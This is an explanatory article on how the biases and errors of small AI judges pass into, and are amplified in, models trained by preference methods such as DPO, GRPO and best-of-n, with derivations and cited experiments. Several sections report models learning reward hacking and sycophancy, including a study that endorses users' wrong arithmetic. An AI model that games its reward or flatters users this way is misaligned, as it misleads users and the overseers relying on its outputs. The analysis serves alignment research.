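# How the biases and errors of small AI judges pass into the language models they train

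## How verdicts from a small judge train a larger model

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, and then usually learns from examples of good answers. Neither stage directly teaches it which of two passable answers is better. Developers therefore add preference training, in which people or a machine compare or score answers and an algorithm makes the model more likely to produce the favored kind. A language model that does the comparing or scoring is called the judge, and many judges are smaller or less able than the model that learns from their verdicts. The model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each possible action, in this case an answer, a probability.

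The policy learns from a judge's mistakes as well as its sound verdicts. Some mistakes cancel out over many thousands of labels. Others reappear in the policy's behavior (transmission), and a few are stronger there than in the judge or the untrained policy (amplification).

The practice goes back to *Constitutional AI*, which Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in 2022. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a model answered prompts, criticized its answers against a written list of principles and revised them, and the revisions served as examples for supervised training. The model then produced pairs of answers, and an AI evaluator chose between them. Bai and colleagues combined these AI preferences with human ones and did not test the two kinds of label against each other.

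Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) ran that test in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google paper that first appeared in 2023. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback; RLHF uses human feedback instead.) On a summarization task, human raters preferred the AI-feedback policy to its supervised starting point 71% of the time. The figure for the human-feedback policy was 73%, and raters were evenly split when they compared the two policies directly. This result made AI feedback respectable, but it came from a larger model training a smaller one: the judge was the large version of Google's PaLM 2, and the policy was the extra-small version.

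### One prompt through the pipeline

In one dialogue from a public set released by Anthropic, a person asks what kind of vegetables offer the most health benefits. One possible answer disclaims medical knowledge and suggests kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage. The other is a question about whether the person means health benefits or, more specifically, nutrients. In the usual pipeline, the policy generates both answers by sampling twice. The judge receives the prompt, the two answers and instructions on what to value, and outputs "1" or "2". Lee and colleagues used the judge's probabilities for those two tokens as a soft label, such as 0.6 to 0.4, and averaged them over both orders of presenting the answers.

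Either way, the result is a preference label showing that, for this prompt, the judge ranked the kale answer above the counter-question. There are three main ways to train a policy on such verdicts.

The oldest fits a separate network, the reward model, that gives every answer a score. It rests on a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

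Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their hidden scores, or rewards, and $\succ$ means "wins against". The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible under this formula.

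Reinforcement learning then takes over. The policy writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is the KL penalty, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy has moved from that copy, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty matters because a reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it learned from. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes the failure the penalty guards against, in which a policy degenerates into gibberish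 because the gibberish scores well.

The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The symbol $\propto$ means "proportional to", and the missing constant, usually written $Z(x)$, makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. So the ideal trained policy is the old policy with every answer reweighted by its reward. If the kale answer has a reward 1 higher than the counter-question, its odds against the counter-question rise by a factor of about 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1, and by a factor of about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Real training pushes the model toward this ideal policy but may not reach it.

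Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found that this solution makes the separate reward model unnecessary. Solve the equation for the reward and you get $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over all possible answers, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt and so drops out of the difference $r_1 - r_2$. What remains is a loss, the quantity that training drives down, which depends on the policy alone:

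$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer that won the comparison, $y_l$ is the one that lost, $\mathbb{E}$ is now the average over all labeled pairs, and the other symbols mean the same as before. This method is called DPO. For the vegetable prompt, the loss falls as the kale answer becomes more probable and the counter-question less probable, both relative to the starting policy.

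DPO gives a preference pair more weight the more the policy's current ranking contradicts the pair's label. A wrong label that contradicts the policy's ranking therefore has more influence on training than a correct label that already agrees with it.

The remaining route dispenses with pairs and uses the judge's score itself as the reward. Lee and colleagues asked a judge to rate each answer from 1 to 10, averaged the ten possible ratings by the judge's probability for each, and rescaled the result to lie between −1 and 1. A common algorithm for rewards of this kind is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for the mathematics model DeepSeekMath. Often the score comes from an automatic check of the final answer, but a judge's rating fits in the same slot. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to one prompt, and each answer gets an advantage:

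$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$ and std is the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less so. The division has a consequence that is easy to miss. Scores of 7, 7, 7 and 8 give advantages of −0.58 (three times) and 1.73. Scores of 2, 2, 2 and 8 give exactly the same advantages. A judge that marks one answer up by a single point, for a bad reason, moves the policy as hard as one that found a real gulf in quality.

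Adding the same amount to a judge's score for every answer to a prompt doesn't affect training under any of these methods. Rafailov and colleagues proved this for the Bradley-Terry model and the KL-penalized objective, and GRPO removes the added amount by subtracting the group's mean. A judge's errors can therefore do harm only if they change how answers to the same prompt score relative to each other, which being equally generous to all of them does not.

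The routes differ in when the judge gives its verdicts. With DPO or a reward model, the judge can label all the answers before the policy starts training. The reward model then goes stale as the policy's answers drift away from the ones the judge labelled. Direct scoring avoids this because the judge scores the policy's current answers. Lee and colleagues compared direct scoring with a reward model on summaries, using a judge the same size as the policy, and raters preferred the directly scored policy 60% of the time. However, direct scoring also exposes the policy to the judge's weaknesses throughout training.

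### Why use a small judge at all

Developers use small judges mostly to save money. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost about $0.06 at GPT-4's 2023 prices, against $0.67 for a human label, and a small judge costs less than GPT-4 did. The saving matters more with direct scoring, since every answer the policy writes needs a verdict. Their schedule for summaries was eight passes over roughly 117,000 posts, which comes to more than 900,000 verdicts if the directly scored run kept to it. For that run they chose the extra-small PaLM 2 as judge to save compute. Even when money is no constraint, if the policy is the most capable model its developer has, every other model available as a judge is weaker.

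A developer who uses a smaller judge gives up accuracy. On summaries, the large PaLM 2 agreed with human preferences 78.0% of the time, the small one 73.8%, and the extra-small one 62.7%, while guessing would give 50%. Human annotators agree with one another on that dataset 73 to 77% of the time, so the large judge had little room to improve. Lee and colleagues also warned that a policy may further amplify biases it picks up from AI labels.

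### A judge a hundred times smaller

In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) asked whether 60-odd percent agreement is good enough. Their models are old, but the design is still instructive. The judge, OPT-125M, had 125 million parameters, and the policies, from the same family, had between 1.3 and 13 billion.

They split about 100,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data into two parts. They trained the judge on the human labels in the first part, using DPO, then hid the human labels in the second part and used the judge to label those pairs. For each pair, they picked the answer whose probability under the judge had risen more during its DPO training, which is how DPO's formula defines the higher reward, rather than asking the judge for a written verdict. They then trained each policy on the judge's labels, and trained a twin on the same pairs with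 the human labels restored.

The main measure was a "gold reward", the average score that a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model gave to the finished policy's answers. For the 1.3-billion-parameter policy, which scored about 2.2 before any fine-tuning, the results were these:

| Labels used in training | Agreement with human labels | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 100% | 4.63 |
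| All of the judge's labels | 60.6% | 4.84 |
| Only those that agree with the human label | 100% | 4.78 |
| Only those that contradict it | 0% | 4.01 |

Tao and Li conclude that a weak judge can match or even exceed human feedback. For this policy, "match" looks right but "exceed" is doubtful. Over five random splits of the data, the average score was 4.81 with the weak judge and 4.67 with human feedback, a gap well within the noise given the reported variances of 0.12 and 0.14. The gap was larger for one stronger policy, Mistral-7B, at 7.90 against 7.19. When GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts, it rated the two kinds of policy nearly even.

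The last row is odd because a policy trained only on verdicts opposite to the human ones still improved a great deal. Some of that improvement may come from the supervised training on the winning answers that precedes DPO, but not all of it, because an equally large set of human labels, picked at random and reversed, left the policy at 1.53, worse than no training. The two sets had very different effects even though neither agreed with any of the human labels.

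Tao and Li's explanation is that the judge erred mainly on pairs whose responses were close in quality. When the judge and the human agreed, the gold scorer gave the winners an average of 5.93 and the losers 3.66. When they disagreed, the judge's choice averaged 5.17 and the human's 5.53, and the judge's choice scored higher in 44.3% of cases. In one of those cases, the vegetable prompt, the human annotator chose the counter-question and the judge chose the kale response, which the gold scorer rated higher, at 6.82 to 3.25.

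That example also shows the study's main weakness. A counter-question may well be the more useful reply to a vague request, but a reward model that favors direct answers would still score it lower. No people rated the finished policies. If the judge and the scorer share a preference, a policy that has learned it will look better rather than biased. Two further reward models gave the same ranking, which supports the result, but they could share the preference too. The study lacks a gold evaluation independent of such preferences, meaning a check by people, by reference answers or by a much stronger model that played no part in training. The GPT-4 evaluation comes closest, but it covers only 100 prompts.

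In the experiment, judges of 125 million, 1.3 billion and 8 billion parameters produced nearly equal policies, and the smallest sometimes beat GPT-4. This doesn't show that a judge's size is unimportant in general, because all three had first learned from human labels on the same kind of dialogue, while GPT-4 worked from a prompt alone. The result may not hold for a small judge used without that training.

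### Random and systematic errors

This evidence suggests that an agreement rate reveals rather little about what a set of labels will teach, because it doesn't show which labels are wrong. A random error is unrelated to any feature of the prompt or the answers. A systematic error depends on a recognizable feature, such as length or the kind of question, so it has a consistent direction that a policy can learn. Systematic errors are not always more harmful, however. Tao and Li's policy reached only 3.91 with random flips at the judge's own error rate, compared with 4.84 with the judge's real labels.

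The errors with the most evidence behind them are these:

- Position bias: the judge favors an answer because it comes first, or because it comes second.
- Length bias: the longer answer wins more often than its content deserves.
- Style bias: lists, emphasis, flattery or favorite words win verdicts on their own account.
- False acceptance: the judge rewards a wrong answer.
- False rejection: the judge does not reward a right answer.
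- Hidden traits: the labels pass on a disposition of the judge that no reader could find in them.

Much of that evidence comes from judges at least as large as the policy, as in the main experiments of Lee and colleagues, because researchers tend to use the best judge available to them. Applying it to small judges requires caution, because the extra-small PaLM 2 agreed with people less often than the large one did, and its position bias favored the second answer instead of the first.

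## Which judge errors cancel out in training and which remain

Imagine a judge whose verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry formula, except that chance reverses a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them, whatever the prompt and the answers. If the better of two answers ought to win with probability $p$, then in the recorded labels it wins with probability

$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon$$

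The better answer wins when the verdict favors it and chance leaves the verdict alone, or when the verdict goes against it and chance reverses that. Subtracting one half from both sides makes the effect easier to see:

$$\tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

If a judge flips its verdicts at random with probability $\varepsilon$ below one half, an answer that should win more than half the time still does, but by a smaller margin.

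When the reward gap between two answers is 1, the better answer wins with probability $p = 0.73$. If random errors reverse one verdict in five, it wins only 64% of the time, and a reward model trained on enough of these labels will learn a gap of 0.57, since $\sigma(0.57)$ is 0.64. Wider gaps shrink proportionally more. A gap of 3 becomes 1.22, and no learned gap can exceed 1.39, because even an answer that should always lose wins a fifth of its comparisons.

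A policy trained on the shrunken reward changes less. With $\beta$ at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the better answer by about 300 instead of 22,000. Training on clean labels with $\beta$ at about 0.18 would have the same effect, so a developer can recover much of the difference by lowering $\beta$ or by using a loss function that accounts for a known flip rate.

Flipped labels also increase the number of labels needed to find the winner of a close pair. The winner's lead has to stand out from chance variation, which falls only with the square root of the number of labels. A flip rate of $\varepsilon$ multiplies the lead by $1-2\varepsilon$, so detecting it takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20%, about 6 times at 30%, and 25 times at 40%.

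In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) derived the same formula for the policy that minimizes the DPO loss. They concluded that DPO does not tolerate noise, because the policy's preference probability ends up wrong by $2\varepsilon\,|p-\tfrac12|$, which is 0.09 in the example above. That error matters if you want accurate probabilities, but by the same formula the policy still favors the better answer as long as $\varepsilon < \tfrac12$.

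Liang and colleagues also worry about the extra weight that DPO gives to labels contradicting the policy. Suppose the policy's implied reward gap has reached 0.57. The 64% of labels that favor the better answer then carry a weight of 0.36 each, and the 36% against it carry 0.64 each. The two groups have equal total weight, so the gap stops growing. The extra weight on contradicting labels therefore causes the shrinkage, but with enough data it doesn't make the policy prefer the worse answer.

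Random errors act in much the same way when the judge's score is itself the reward. If a judge gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and errs at random at rate $\varepsilon$, then right answers average $1-\varepsilon$ and wrong ones average $\varepsilon$, so the difference is again $1-2\varepsilon$. GRPO complicates this because it divides by the spread of scores within a group. In a group of eight right answers, a perfect judge gives every answer the same score and the policy doesn't change. If the judge marks one of them wrong, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get 0.38 each. These advantages are noise, and their effect averages out over many groups if the mistakes are random.

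A judge that always outputs its most probable verdict makes the same mistake every time it is given the same input, so asking it again doesn't help. Its errors all have causes, and they behave like random errors only if the model being trained can't learn a pattern in them.

### A bias becomes part of the reward

Now let the judge respond to some feature $\varphi$ of an answer, such as its length, as well as to its quality:

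$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + b\,\varphi(x,y), \qquad P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\Delta r + b\,\Delta\varphi\big)$$

Here $b$ is the strength of the bias, and $\Delta$ denotes the difference between the two answers. Suppose a judge adds 0.5 to the reward for every 100 tokens. An answer that is worse by 0.8 but 200 tokens longer then leads by 0.2 and wins 55% of the time, compared with 31% under an unbiased judge.

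The labels are exactly what a Bradley-Terry model with the reward $r + b\varphi$ would produce, so the fit converges on that reward, bias included. A hundred times as many labels make the estimate of $b$ about ten times as precise. No number of labels from this judge can separate the bias from real quality, because an unbiased judge would give the same labels if longer answers really were better by 0.5 per 100 tokens. Random flips on top of the bias don't remove it, because they shrink the combined gap without changing its sign, so 160 extra tokens still make up for a deficit of 0.8.

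Telling bias from quality requires information from outside the judge, but perhaps not much. *Strength from Weakness* (Robinson, Jegelka and Sra, 2020) analyzes learning from a few true labels together with many cheap, related ones. The cheap labels are used to learn which features of the input matter, and the true labels to learn how those features map to the right answer. With $n$ true labels alone, prediction error above the best achievable ordinarily shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Adding cheap labels can improve this to $1/n$, if their number grows at least as fast as $n^2$ and the features that predict them are also useful for the true task. The theory isn't about preference data, but it fits the length example well. A reward model can learn to recognize both quality and length from a biased judge's labels, then learn from the true labels how much each should count.

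An agreement rate can hide a bias like this one. Suppose every pair has a quality gap of 0.8 and a length difference of 200 tokens, and the better answer is the longer one half the time. The biased judge picks the better answer in 86% of comparisons where it is longer and 45% where it is shorter, or 65% overall. A judge with no length bias, but with 9% of its verdicts flipped at random, also picks the better answer 65% of the time. With enough labels, a reward model fitted to the randomly erring judge ranks every pair correctly. One fitted to the biased judge misranks the half of the pairs in which the better answer is shorter, and extra labels only make those wrong rankings more certain.

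### Errors that fall unevenly

The algebra for random flips also works when the flip rate differs between types of pairs. The ranking stays correct for every type of pair with a flip rate below one half. In the length example, the bias has the same effect as a 63% flip rate on pairs where the better answer is shorter, so the ranking is wrong for those pairs.

A systematic error therefore doesn't always teach the policy to prefer worse answers. A judge that gets 10% of its verdicts wrong on cooking and 40% wrong on tax law makes systematic errors. But if the tax law errors don't favor any particular kind of answer, they only shrink the reward gaps between better and worse answers, and the policy learns tax law more slowly than cooking. The harm is greatest when the judge is wrong more often than right on a kind of answer pair that the policy can recognize.

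Noise that falls mostly on close pairs does even less harm. A judge that is less sensitive to quality might respond to a gap of 1 as a perfect judge would to a gap of 0.57. It picks the better answer 64% of the time overall, the same as the judge with 20% random flips, but on a gap of 3 it is right 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the judge with random flips. Its mistakes also do less harm, because a policy loses very little quality by preferring the worse of two answers that are almost equally good.

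Tao and Li's 125-million-parameter judge seems to have made mostly this kind of error, which helps explain why its labels trained a much better policy than labels flipped at random at the same error rate. By the formula above, random flips at the judge's 39.4% error rate would multiply the number of labels needed for close pairs by about 22.

When two answers are nearly equal in quality, a judge's errors are harmless only if they don't consistently favor one kind of answer. Even a slight bias toward longer answers will decide most of the verdicts in these cases. The model being trained will often produce such pairs when it generates both answers.

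How an annotator or judge records a close call also matters. A winner-loser label is the same for a near tie as for a clear win, while a graded label shows that the gap was small. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on human labels with seven grades, from −3 ("significantly worse") to +3 ("significantly better"). Their method learns from the data how large a reward gap each grade stands for. On RewardBench, a public set of answer pairs with a known winner, a model trained this way made 282 ranking errors, against 433 for one trained only on winners and losers. The average reward gap on wrongly ranked pairs was also smaller, at 0.5 against 3.8, although separately trained reward models may not share a scale.

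### Experiments with corrupted labels

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared random and length-based errors directly. They trained Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on Anthropic's dialogue data after flipping some of the labels. In one series they flipped labels at random. In the other they used the lengths of the answers to decide which labels to flip, so that the data came to favor shorter answers. They then measured how often the trained policy's implied reward ranked the winner of a test pair above the loser, where guessing would give 50%. With DPO the results were these:

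| Flip rate | Random flips | Length-based flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Random flips at a rate of 20% barely lowered accuracy, while length-based flips at a rate of 10% brought DPO's accuracy most of the way down to chance. The derivation predicts the direction of this effect, but its size is hard to explain. If long and short answers had won equally often before the flips, and the rate refers to all pairs, then flipping 10% of the labels would give the shorter answer 60% of the wins. That corresponds to a bias of about 0.4 in reward, which should reduce ranking accuracy much less than it did. Accuracy under length-based flips also rises between 10% and 20%, which is odd if the bias is growing. The figures have no error bars, so the contrast between the columns is more reliable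 than any single entry. They also measure only how the policies rank given answers, so they don't show whether the policies went on to write shorter ones.

The same experiment tested Dr. DPO, a variant of DPO built to withstand noisy labels. It beat plain DPO at every rate of random flips. With length-based flips, it did better at a rate of 10%, but its accuracy fell to 49.2% at 20% and 44.9% at 40%. An accuracy that far below 50% suggests that the policy has learned a rule that runs against the test labels. This is probably because a robust method gives less weight to labels that fit badly with the others, and once a bias is consistent enough, those are often the correct ones.

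Afsharrad and colleagues corrupted their graded labels in two ways before training Llama-3.1-8B as a reward model. They either moved a label one grade up or down, with equal chance, or replaced it with a grade drawn at random. Average accuracy on RewardBench was as follows, with 0.5 as chance level:

| Share of labels corrupted | Moved by one grade | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.843 | 0.843 |
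| 25% | 0.828 | 0.804 |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.757 |
| 75% | 0.808 | 0.722 |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.532 |

Afsharrad and colleagues call the one-grade moves "systematic shift noise", but the error was random, because each label had an equal chance of moving up or down. The result therefore doesn't contradict the derivation, even though the noise changed every label and did no harm. The moves were also too small to reverse a winner, since a label of +1 could become 0 or +2 but never −1.

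A judge that scored every answer one point too high would also do no harm, because the extra point cancels, but this experiment doesn't test that. A consistent bias of one grade toward the longer answer would not cancel, so it could do harm.

The last column fits the derivation well. Replacing half the labels with random ones halves the average lead, just as flipping 25% of the labels at random would. Replacing three quarters leaves a quarter of the lead and multiplies the number of labels needed by 16, yet the reward model still reached an accuracy of 0.722. Accuracy dropped close to chance only when every label was random.

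### Limited data and memorized labels

All this arithmetic assumes there are enough labels for random errors to average out. A preference dataset usually has only one label per pair, so the errors have to average out across pairs. If one label about a recipe is wrong, correct labels on similar recipes have to outweigh it.

That fails if the policy learns the label of each pair separately. For a single label, the DPO loss keeps falling as the implied gap grows in the labeled direction, however large the gap already is. A large model that makes many passes over a small dataset can therefore memorize the flipped labels along with the correct ones.

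Afsharrad and colleagues found no sign that the reward model memorized wrong labels in five passes over a training set of fewer than 9,000 pairs. As they moved more labels by one grade, the model's fit to its training labels got worse, but its accuracy on clean data held steady. When every label was random, the fit to the training labels barely improved, whereas a model that had memorized them would have fitted them well. The model might still memorize wrong labels if it were trained for longer.

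Random errors can make the policy worse even without memorization. Cho and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with SimPO, a relative of DPO that scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and needs no frozen copy of the policy. They measured the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares the policy's answers with those of a reference model, with a correction for length. The win rate was 17.1% before preference training. It rose to 32.1% with the original labels but only to 25.1% when a fifth of the labels were randomly flipped, so the flips removed nearly half of the gain. Liang and colleagues cite an even steeper loss, in which 10% more noise cut DPO's win rate by 30%. Random flips can therefore leave a ranking almost intact, as they did on Pythia at 20%, and still produce a noticeably worse policy in another setup.

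Wrong labels are hard to identify and delete. A flipped label tends to have a higher loss than a correct one, but Liang and colleagues prove that this difference is reliable only when the policy is already close to its final state. If 30% of the labels are flipped at random and the better answer in a typical pair should win 60% of the time, the policy's preference probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of their final values.

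Cho and colleagues had the same difficulty with their own method, which gives less weight to pairs whose ranking is easily upset by a small change in the policy's parameters. After one pass over data with 20% of labels randomly flipped, flipped labels made up 30.1% of the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights. That is more than their 20% share of the data, but about 70% of these low-weight pairs had unflipped labels.

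### When the policy is stronger than the judge

Whether a policy can learn a pattern in a judge's errors depends partly on the policy. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned models from the GPT-4 family on labels from much weaker models. The stronger models consistently outperformed the models that had labeled their data, so they could not have copied every mistake. Larger models trained this way also agreed with the weak model's mistakes less often than smaller ones did. If a model already understands a task, the right answers seem to be easier for it to learn than a weaker model's particular mistakes.

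The students nevertheless fell well short of the same models trained on true labels. On the task closest to preference training, predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, they closed only a small part of that gap. A strong model's greater ability to recognize its judge's confusions may also be little help against a simple bias, such as favoring longer answers, because the model can detect length at least as easily as the judge can.

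Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, found a related difference between erratic and steady misbehavior. They fine-tuned open models to misbehave, then trained each one further on its own answers, which were selected or revised by methods meant to make a model agree with itself. In models that had learned reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, the behavior became rarer in 63% of 175 runs. In models that had learned sycophancy, here endorsing a user's wrong arithmetic, it became rarer in only 25% of 174 runs. The reward hacking varied from answer to answer, while the sycophantic answers followed a fixed template of validation and praise.

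The same broad pattern appeared when a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model chose the answers, but it did not hold at every scale. In ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking never became rarer.

For methods that keep the highest-scoring of several answers, Africa and Mani also prove a version of the split between errors that cancel and errors that remain. Selection makes a bad behavior more common if higher-scoring answers show it more often, and less common if they show it less often. Selecting on a score unrelated to the behavior has no effect on it. When they checked this on a 70-billion-parameter model, the rate of reward hacking stayed between 47% and 56% from the lowest-scoring tenth of answers to the highest, so selection should have changed little. In a separate test on an 8-billion-parameter model, training on one unselected answer per prompt reduced reward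 hacking about as much as choosing among several did, or more. Africa and Mani attribute most of the change to how the training answers as a whole differ from what the model would normally write.

In another experiment, labels from a weaker model gave better results than labels from a stronger one. Africa and Mani took an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned reward hacking and replaced part of its training answers with answers from another model. With an 8-billion-parameter source, the reported reduction in reward hacking grew from 19.5% with no replacement to 39.0% with half the answers replaced. With a 70-billion-parameter source, the reduction shrank from 24.9% to 2.4%. They suggest that a weaker labeler may be preferable when label quality is uncertain.

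The experiment is too weak to support that advice. The two conditions with no replacement should be identical, yet they differ by 5.4 points. Africa and Mani define their changes as percentage points, but the reported starting rate of reward hacking was 22.78%, so it could not have fallen by 39 points. The weaker source is the instruction-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter model in the main text, but the base version in the appendix. The experiment also covers only one policy and one behavior, and its weaker labeler is the same size as the policy.

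These labels are also whole answers for the policy to imitate. A judge that only chooses between two of the policy's answers adds no text of its own, so the explanation that Africa and Mani favor, a change in the training text itself, would apply much less.

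## How optimization turns a slight bias into a strong habit

A bias that survives in the labels can grow well beyond the size it had in the judge. The reason lies in the formula for the ideal trained policy, which multiplies the probability of each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescales. Suppose the judge's reward contains a bonus $b$ for some feature, say a closing offer of further help, and that answers with and without it are otherwise equally good. If $p$ is the share of answers with the feature before training and $p'$ the share afterwards, then

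$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{b}{\beta}\right)$$

If a feature appears in 10% of the starting answers, its odds are 1 to 9. With a bonus of 0.3 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, training multiplies those odds by $e^3$, or about 20, so the feature ends up in about 69% of answers.

Shown two otherwise equal answers, the same judge would pick the one with the feature only 57% of the time, which a developer could easily dismiss as a mild preference. But the policy doesn't copy the judge's rate of choosing the feature. It maximizes a reward in which the feature always pays, and only the KL penalty holds it back. The final share depends on the ratio of bonus to penalty and on the starting share:

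| Share before training | $b/\beta = 0.3$ | $b/\beta = 1$ | $b/\beta = 3$ | $b/\beta = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 12.9% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 16.9% | 60.0% |
| 10% | 13.0% | 23.2% | 69.1% | 94.3% |
| 50% | 57.4% | 73.1% | 95.3% | 99.3% |

### The same selection in best-of-n sampling and GRPO

In best-of-n sampling, a model writes $n$ answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, either to show a user or to train on. If the judge gives a bonus for some feature and the answers would otherwise tie, the kept answer has the feature whenever at least one of the $n$ does. If 10% of the model's answers have the feature, this happens 57% of the time with 8 answers and 81% with 16. A bonus of 0.003 has the same effect here as one of 0.3, because either is enough to break the tie.

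Real answers differ in quality, which weakens the effect. If quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a bonus of 0.3 raises the feature's share only from 10% to about 16% with 16 answers, because quality usually determines which answer wins. The exponential formula gives nearly the same share when the two methods move the policy equally far. Best of $n$ moves it by $\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$, which is 1.8 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) for $n = 16$, and a $\beta$ of about 0.52 moves it by the same amount.

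With that much variation in quality, a $\beta$ of 0.1 would put the ideal policy about 50 nats from the starting model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) puts best-of-n sampling with 60,000 answers at only about 10 nats. Training therefore moves toward the 69% in the example, but a real run may stop well short of it.

GRPO can amplify a small bias because it divides score differences by the group's standard deviation, which can give a one-point difference the same weight as a wide gap. If the answers in a group would otherwise tie, the size of the bonus from the judge's bias doesn't matter. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, the division leaves only the sign of the score difference.

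When a judge gives fractional scores, nearly every group of answers has some difference in score for training to enlarge. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes an extreme case from training recommendation models. The reward was the share of 40 people who had named an item, and an answer that matched only one person's choice could get the same advantage as one that matched all 40. One such run became unstable, but another with a control on answer length trained normally, so the paper treats this as a worst case.

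In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the division by training Llama-3.1-8B with a reward model of the same size, 8 billion parameters. Removing the division raised the trained model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.7% to 52.6%, and its score on a creative writing benchmark from 61.1% to 68.1%. The division made little difference on math problems whose answers were checked automatically. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to noise, which the division enlarges when the answers are close in quality. The problem is worse with a bias, which, unlike noise, doesn't average out over many groups.

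### What sets the direction of drift

The examples so far assume that the feature is unrelated to quality. In practice a judge may favor flattery a little while the flattering answers are worse in other ways, and then it isn't obvious which way the policy will move. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the answer for any behavior. Let $g(x,y)$ measure how strongly an answer shows the behavior. Under the ideal policy,

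$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

(Here $\beta$ is the penalty weight, as before; Shapira and colleagues use it for the inverse.) The proof starts from the average of $g$ under the new policy, which is the starting policy's average of $g\,e^{r/\beta}$ divided by its average of $e^{r/\beta}$. Subtracting the starting policy's average of $g$ leaves the covariance of $g$ and $e^{r/\beta}$, divided by the same denominator. The behavior therefore becomes more common if, among the starting policy's answers, it tends to occur in those with high $e^{r/\beta}$.

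For a behavior that an answer either shows or doesn't, the right-hand side becomes

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average values of $e^{r/\beta}$ among answers with and without the behavior. In the 10% example this is $0.09 \times 19.1 / 2.91$, a rise of 59 percentage points, which agrees with the odds formula. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the starting policy almost never or almost always shows the behavior.

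When the penalty is strong, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the test becomes the mean-gap condition, where the behavior spreads if answers that show it have a higher mean reward than answers that don't.

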